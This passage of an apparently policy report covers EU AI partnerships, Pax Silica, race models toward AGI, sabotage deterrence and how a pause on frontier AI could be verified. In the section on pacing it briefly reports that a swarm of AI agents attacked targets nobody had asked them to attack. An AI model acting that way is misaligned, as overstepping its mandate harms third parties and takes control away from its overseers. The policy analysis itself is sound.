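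The EU also has digital partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada. These agreements are non-binding and have no large budget of their own, but they bring ministers together regularly and can lead to something useful. At a meeting in December 2025, for example, the EU and Canada signed a memorandum on AI and agreed to cooperate on AI factories and supercomputers, according to EEAS's *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council*.

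Ten months later Canada joined EuroHPC. Norway and the UK had already joined, although the UK takes part only in its research activities. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (2026), Canadian researchers and businesses will get access to JUPITER. This adds users to an existing machine, and will add computing power only if Canada contributes money or machines of its own.

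### Pax Silica

Pax Silica covers the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American think tank, lists seven founders in December 2025: the US, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories.

The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June, hoping for closer coordination with trusted partners and new business for European companies, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own. Agence Europe's *EU member states set to authorise Commission* reports that some governments feared the US might try to divide the member states. France called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led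 chip pact*. Supporters argue that Europe doesn't make enough advanced chips to manage alone, so it should help write the rules.

Pax Silica has so far given its members few rights. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that the Commission has confirmed the declaration is not legally binding. In November, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Singapore, a founding member, and three other countries in the region while it worked out how to comply with new American rules. *26 November 2026* (seldon.report, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, adds that lenders withheld about $500 million from a Singapore cloud company that planned to lease computing power to China's ByteDance. Washington acted because Chinese developers were using these countries to get American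 chips. If it has a similar concern about Europe, a European data centre can't expect its government's signature on the declaration to protect it.

Under the U.S. Department of State's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, about $50 million will pay for a system that tracks AI chips and minerals through customs, starting in Panama. Only American organisations could apply for the money, and the department says the fund should bring "multi-billion dollar deals for U.S. companies". The system could still help Europe, because its tamper-proof record of who had held each shipment would make it harder to divert servers to China or Russia.

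### Canada as an associate member

In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen proposed making Canada the EU's first associate member and forming a "tech alliance" with it, according to the European Commission. The two sides launched an Alliance for the Future in Montréal on 30 October. They have yet to define associate membership, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, wants to settle by June 2027 (Euronews' *Canada aims to become EU's 'associate member' by June 2027* (2026)). Smith (2026), in *Digital trade and critical minerals emerge as key pieces*, reported before the summit that the leaders cared less about defining the status than about more immediate goals.

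The EU treaties don't mention associate members, and only European states can apply for full membership. The most likely legal basis for associate membership is an association agreement under Article 217 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which needs the consent of the European Parliament and every member state's government. That could take years. The EU's trade agreement with Canada has applied provisionally since 2017, but several member states still haven't ratified it. Canada joined EuroHPC much faster, and doing so did more for AI, so Canada and the EU have good reason to pursue practical cooperation without waiting for the new status.

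### Four further steps

| Step | Legal basis | Likely members | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled purchase of chips and compute | EuroHPC's founding regulation | EU, Norway, Canada, perhaps the UK | American suppliers and licences |
| Joint evaluation of frontier models | AI Act, plus confidentiality agreements | EU, UK, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore | Developers' fear of fines |
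| Common export-control group | EU dual-use regulation and each partner's own law | EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, informally Taiwan | Lost sales and Chinese retaliation |
| Mutual supply guarantees | A new treaty under Articles 207 and 218 of the same EU treaty | EU, UK, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea | Governments keep scarce goods at home |

**Buying chips jointly** in one large order might get a lower price. A 5 per cent discount on the $40 billion of American chips the EU said it intended to buy would save about €1.7 billion, nearly as much as the public money committed to the gigafactories. But chipmakers have little reason to give discounts when chips are scarce. An earlier place in the queue would be worth more, and a single country can sometimes negotiate that alone. In October 2025 Nvidia announced it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies.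 Sharing finished data centres may therefore be more useful than buying chips together. Demand for running models peaks in working hours, so Canada and Europe could use each other's idle machines.

**Joint evaluation** would be the cheapest step, and much of the groundwork exists. Government testing bodies from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, South Korea and other countries formed a network in November 2024. In July 2025, members jointly tested AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in several languages. The Commission now also wants to work with like-minded partners on verification and early warning. The AI Act allows it to share confidential information with foreign authorities that have signed a suitable agreement.

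Developers give UK AISI access voluntarily, partly because it can't fine them, as the EU's AI Office can. If British testers passed their results to Brussels, American companies might stop cooperating with both. The institutes could avoid this by sharing test methods and urgent warnings but not detailed results. They could start with a regular joint estimate of how far behind China is, since Europe now relies mostly on American estimates and testing Chinese open-weight models requires nobody's permission.

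Governments can align their export controls without a new treaty. In 2024 Britain, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Canada and the US introduced nearly identical controls on quantum computers without waiting for Russia to agree in the Wassenaar group. The partners could do the same for the chipmaking parts and services discussed earlier. They could also negotiate with Washington together, because the MATCH Act threatens Japanese toolmakers as well as ASML.

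**Supply guarantees.** The EU and its partners could guarantee each other computing power in a shortage, much as oil importers do with oil. Members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks worth at least 90 days of their net imports, and they have agreed to share supplies in a severe shortage. Stored AI chips would soon be outdated, so it would be better to reserve part of a working data centre. On the earlier assumptions about serving a large model, a tenth of the seven gigafactories' planned capacity could serve about 375,000 people at a time. That would be enough for many hospitals and public authorities, if the partners also had the right to run a good model on it.

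Partners have reason to doubt that Europe would keep such a promise. In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of 250,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine to Australia, with the Commission's support, because Europe was short of vaccine. A guarantee would be more believable if each country's reserve sat on another member's territory, so that a country that broke the promise would risk its own supply.

### What NATO and Ukraine offer

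NATO can help European AI companies mainly as a customer. In 2025 it bought a system for analysing intelligence and planning operations from the American company Palantir in about six months, which is very fast for military procurement. Similar orders could give a European developer steady revenue. The NATO Innovation Fund, which 24 allies finance, also invests in start-ups, but it has only €1 billion to spend over 15 years, less than Mistral raised in a single round.

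Ukraine can supply a huge amount of data from a current war, which no other partner can. Reuters reported in December 2024 that one Ukrainian system had collected two million hours of drone footage. Developers can use such footage to teach drones to recognise vehicles or to test whether drones still work when an enemy jams their signals. In January 2026 the Ukrainian defence minister said allies would be able to train AI on Ukraine's combat data.

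The EU plans to fund joint projects with Ukrainian companies using the money left in SAFE, its €150 billion defence loan scheme. Canada has joined SAFE, but talks with Britain broke down in November 2025 over how much it should pay. Ukraine's drone data would help Europe defend itself against Russia much more than it would help anyone build AGI. Ukraine also has to control who sees the data, because Russia could use leaked footage to find out what the drones fail to recognise.

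### A third empire or a countermodel?

In May 2026, CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, set out the EU's options in *AI Governance and Geopolitics*. The study compares governments by how much the state controls AI and how concentrated private power is. In China, private companies follow the state's aims. The study finds that the US is moving in the same direction, because its AI Action Plan treats the whole industry as a national asset. Middle powers have little control over AI because the strongest companies are foreign.

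The EU could try to become a third "digital empire" with its own champions. CERRE advises against this because Europe is far behind, its companies struggle to grow, and no EU institution could direct an industry as Beijing does. CERRE prefers a "countermodel" with countries such as the UK, Canada, Japan and Singapore, which have similar goals for AI policy and the same difficulty influencing companies outside their jurisdiction. The EU would contribute its competition law and its Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest platforms. CERRE also wants to promote open models and common standards, so that AI becomes an ordinary input that many companies can supply.

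Amazon and Microsoft supported the project. Both sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, so they could profit if models became interchangeable. But CERRE also calls for continued competition enforcement against large technology companies, which is not in their interest.

A more serious problem is that CERRE's countermodel works best if no developer pulls far ahead. If one did, shared rules would not give the partners access to its model. Washington barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models a month after the study appeared. The countermodel is a reasonable plan for regulating and using AI, but it would do little to lengthen the democracies' lead over China. Agreement on rules may be easier than CERRE suggests, however. Japan passed a law specifically on AI in 2025, and South Korea's has applied since January 2026, although the study says that middle powers have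 typically not passed such laws.

### Would the partners stay together?

Free-riding is easiest to prevent when partners can limit a benefit to those who pay for it. Suppose ten partners could build a €10 billion data centre worth €2 billion to each. Each would like the other nine to pay, but the group can refuse computing time to any country that doesn't contribute. Partners can't withhold the benefits of export controls in this way. Every democracy benefits if China gets fewer chips, including those that gave up no sales, while the Netherlands and Japan would bear most of the cost.

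Several partners also want their own national AI champions. South Korea funds a contest for a national AI model, and in January 2026 it eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest technology companies, partly because its entry used components of Alibaba's Qwen. A government that cares this much about a model's origin is unlikely to accept a French one. Companies may cooperate more easily. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that Germany's SAP and Canada's Cohere sell AI to businesses together. It also quotes Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who thinks neither Canada nor Europe has enough scale to compete alone.

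American pressure is a greater danger to the group. *Carney, top EU official push Canada associate membership and wider alliance* (Gillies, 2026) reports that Trump has said Canada's arrangement with the EU could be a "hostile act" and threatened tariffs on Europe. Similar pressure worked in June 2025, when Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Japan and South Korea would find it even harder to resist, because they rely on American troops for their defence. Pressure can also bring partners closer, and von der Leyen and Carney presented their alliance as a response to economic coercion. Still, joint research and testing are much more likely to survive American pressure than a plan to shut American companies out of public contracts.

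The partners' interests in China differ too. In January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods to Japan's military after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan. In the same month, Canada made a deal with China that cut tariffs on Chinese electric cars and Canadian farm products. South Korea has to consider its memory-chip factories in China, which need foreign equipment and Chinese permission to operate. Partners can also restrict trade with each other, as Japan did in 2019 when it tightened controls on photoresist exports to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour.

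These differences make it unlikely that all the partners will join a single alliance with the same duties. The Prime Minister of Canada describes the Alliance for the Future as a "variable geometry" of like-minded nations, which suggests that countries could join only the parts that suit them. South Korea could then test models with Europe without endangering its factories in China. But this flexibility would also let governments avoid the expensive parts, above all export controls and supply guarantees.

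## Does trying to stay ahead make AGI more dangerous?

A race makes AGI more dangerous if developers take less care in order to move faster. A large lead can reduce that danger, but only if the leader uses it to slow down. So far, the leading companies have mostly delayed releases, not research. Europe is too far behind to put much pressure on them. Europe could help verify a slowdown, but the United States and China have not agreed on one.

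### The case for a lead

Supporters of a democratic lead worry that if AGI gives a country military power that others can't match, an authoritarian government could use it against its neighbours and its own citizens. Anthropic also argues that democracies should lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder called this Cold War logic because the members would use supply chains and export controls to wall themselves off from autocracies.

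A lead can also give a developer time to stop and test a model without losing first place, if the lead is a year rather than a few weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He now wants one because AI increasingly helps to build its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

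A lead may last longer than it appears to, because a follower learns from the leader's methods and has less to learn as it catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. The 12 months are an assumption borrowed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For that assumption to hold, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress must come from the leader.

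The Toda Peace Institute objects that governance must extend beyond a democratic coalition if the risks are as large as Amodei says. An engineered virus would not stay in the country where someone made it. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next major advance in AI capability. Amodei also wants talks with authoritarian governments, so they disagree mainly about who should have the authority to restrict dangerous systems.

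### Has any leader slowed down?

Companies have sometimes held back finished models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety work. More recently, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos. Neither company is known to have stopped work on its next model in the meantime.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check that, although the company has begun giving independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants laws that limit how fast AI can improve itself.

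Beijing has reason to doubt that Americans would use their AI lead only to be careful. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations, presumably against China and Iran.

No single company can use the American lead over China to slow down. If Anthropic stopped for four months, OpenAI or Google would probably pass it before any Chinese developer did. Gan examines this problem in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), using a model of the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

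| Companies in the race | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common speed limit | 69 months | 6% |

The 75 per cent is also an assumption. If it were 25 per cent, the common limit would reduce it to about 4 per cent. Comparing one company with all three is more useful. If one company slows to the common limit alone, its rivals slow only a little, and the world gets about 27 per cent of the benefit of a rule that binds everyone. A national lead therefore makes development safer only if the leading country's companies slow down together.

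### A race model in numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which safety costs speed. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

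If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader picks the highest safety level at which the second team has no reason to overtake it:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the follower's is 0.5 and enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, so winning would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower doesn't race.

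If the leader chose a higher safety level of 0.7, the follower could win with a level just under 0.4. The follower would race, because winning that way is worth more to it than the 0.35 it would get from the leader's success.

| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Half the lead | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 70% |
| Twice the enmity | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
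| Larger lead, more enmity | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |

Both sides of the debate can cite this result, because a larger lead makes the leader safer but measures that increase hostility can cancel the benefit.

In another version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Safety is then µ ÷ (e × n), where n is the number of teams and µ is the highest capability a team can have. With µ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams and 67 per cent for three. Two teams that know each other's capabilities face an average risk of 67 per cent, so openness raises the risk in this model. This counts against more transparency between rivals, but the model leaves out the main reason for transparency, which is to let rivals agree on safety and check that everyone complies.

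Making AI safer does not always slow development, because a model that reliably follows instructions is also a better product. But in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often, and participants also reacted to what their opponent had just done. A game with simple rules is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests that fear of losing, as well as appetite for risk, can lead to unsafe development.

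### National projects and the threat of sabotage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a national project to win the race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the paper accepts for the sake of argument that it would give its first owner decisive military power. A nuclear-armed rival would then have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished, because the rival's nuclear weapons might not deter anyone once the project succeeded.

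Secrecy wouldn't solve this. If spies can steal the results, the rival keeps pace, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. Progress fast enough to give such an advantage would also leave little time to learn how to control the system. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could become too powerful for their own country's courts and parliament to restrain.

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better if p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent.

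The result depends heavily on how much a government values racing while its rival holds back. If it puts that value at 9 instead of 2, it will hold back only if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. If it puts the value above 10, it will race whatever it expects its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman describe a government that would race because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own system and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one otherwise. An agreement could change that decision if inspections brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

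They expect inspections to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This argument is less convincing now that frontier developers sell their strongest models to ordinary businesses. The danger of an attack may also be smaller than they suggest. American companies openly say they want to build AGI, yet there is no known Chinese attack meant to stop them.

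The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang think the fear of sabotage could keep the peace. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence in which each major power knows that its rivals could disable a bid for dominance, for example through cyberattacks, so none would gain from trying. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, and are not calling for attacks.

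One objection to deterrence is that a bid for dominance can look like an ordinary training run, so a government might attack too early or notice too late. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that deterrence may also not last, because new technology can undermine it. If a country moved its data centres underground, its rivals might feel they had to strike before construction finished. Defenders of deterrence can reply that states can already sabotage each other's projects, so they need rules for this danger.

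MAIM would put Europe in a difficult position. American data centres on European soil and ASML's factories could become targets, while few European governments could make a credible threat of their own.

### Would a European contender make the race worse?

A European project that stays far behind adds almost no pressure in the race model. If Europe joins the example above with a capability of 0.4, the leader's lead over the second team is unchanged and the risk stays at 40 per cent. If Europe joins with 0.7, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 80 per cent.

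But Europe and the United States are allies. With an enmity of only 0.2 between them, the leader could keep its safety at 0.5 without giving Europe a reason to overtake it, and the risk would be 50 per cent. This extends the original model, which assumes that all teams dislike each other equally. It suggests that a modest European fallback AI model would not make the race more dangerous, while a successful €800 billion attempt to catch up would carry some risk even between allies.

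European developers might also take more risks, as the trailing players in the experiment did. A company with 12 to 18 months to catch up has a reason to shorten its tests.

European data centres could affect the risks from AGI even if Europe trains no models in them. Sarah Weiler, who studies foreign policy at the University of Strathclyde, objects in a response to the *Europe 2031* scenario by Juijn and colleagues that a huge European build-out could speed up AI development, give American companies more power and distract from global efforts to slow down. A defender of the scenario replied that Europe can't do much about these dangers unless it has some power of its own. Europe currently has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, so it does little to increase or reduce them. If it expands, it could gain some influence by making safety testing a condition for using publicly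 funded sites.

### Do export controls prevent an agreement?

Amodei wants the US to negotiate with China on safety and keep its export controls. He considers the next several years the critical period and sees "no reason to give a giant boost" to Chinese AI during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Opponents of racing fear it will drive the two countries apart. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race makes it much harder for them to cooperate on essential safety research and encourages secrecy that prevents public debate.

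In the race model, controls reduce the risk only if they increase the lead by a larger factor than they increase enmity. The last row of the table shows a case where they don't.

Gan's work on agreements supports keeping the controls. If one side secretly breaks a pause, the other needs time to notice and respond. In the main example, the leader has 12 months before a follower catches up. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, that would fall to 4.4 months, and deterring a secret advance would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Fewer chips in China would therefore make a pause easier to enforce. But China would also have to sign the agreement, and it may not want to lock itself into second place.

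Export controls don't seem to prevent talks. In September 2026, while the controls were in force, Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Nobody has tested whether the controls would prevent a limit on development. The Netherlands and the EU could offer to relax some lithography controls in exchange for inspections, but China could make more chips with the extra machines, which would leave less time to respond if it cheated.

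### Attempts at restraint in 2026

In June, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause that developers could verify. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* notes that this would require a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, agreed limits on speed, and a body with the authority to call the pause. None of these existed. The day before, OpenAI had argued that no single company should decide the pace of AI and that democratic governments must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

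By autumn, the debate had moved from pausing to "pacing". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears, in one country or worldwide. The organization's earlier plan put an international agreement first, but it now thinks starting with national rules may be better.

Ursula von der Leyen adopted the phrase on 16 September. The European Commission plans to invite the main frontier developers to discuss how Europe can support the industry's own efforts. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), critics said this was not enough. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric copied "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found no clear red lines and no answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system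 was under human control. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reported that Members of the European Parliament were divided and that sceptics noted most leading developers are outside Europe.

The White House chose self-regulation. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so Gan expects it to lower risk somewhat without slowing anyone down.

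France organised the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The Next Web reported that signatories promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and share alerts about serious incidents, but that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, so the call covers only part of frontier AI development.

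Talks between the US and China matter most because nearly all frontier developers are in those two countries. After the September summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He sounded more open in November, when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary. The US Treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements. An incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a crisis, but it would not limit what either country builds.

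### What would inspectors have to check?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out what governments would need to restrain AI development. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Under the plan, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the compute limit useless, and let rivals verify all of this.

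The plan focuses on training because running a model is much harder to police. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and no government could prove that it had deleted every copy.

Counting chips would still be difficult. The median estimate is that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If inspectors missed that many, a hidden project would have enough for one to 14 large training runs. At the power per chip planned for the gigafactories, 10,000 chips would use about 15 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial site could conceal.

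Better algorithms make the task harder every year. Barnett cites estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years at the low end of that range, or fewer than 200 after one year at the high end. The plan therefore includes limits on research, which might involve regular interviews with leading scientists. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse such methods and that publishing them could help people evade the rules.

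A pause also becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts. If both countries keep adding chips while they pause model development, a cheater can advance faster each month. In Gan's example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than six after two years. The pause stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. Halving those costs extends that limit to almost 32 months, and doubling them makes the pause unworkable from the start. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring, a stop to chip purchases or both.

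Europe could help reduce those costs. ASML's delivery records for its EUV machines would give inspectors a list of factories to watch and a rough upper limit on how many advanced chips those factories can make. This advantage will shrink if China builds its own EUV machines. EU inspectors have also checked civilian nuclear material in member states for decades under the Euratom treaty, and the International Atomic Energy Agency is based in Vienna. Nuclear inspectors know how to seal equipment, compare records and negotiate access to sensitive sites, although they can't tell what a chip is computing.

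Inspectors need equipment that can tell a training run from ordinary use without revealing customers' data. The EU could test prototypes in the gigafactories, the data centres it helps to pay for, and invite American and Chinese engineers to try to fool the equipment. The tests would need the operators' consent and strict protection for customers, but they wouldn't require the US and China to agree on a pause first.
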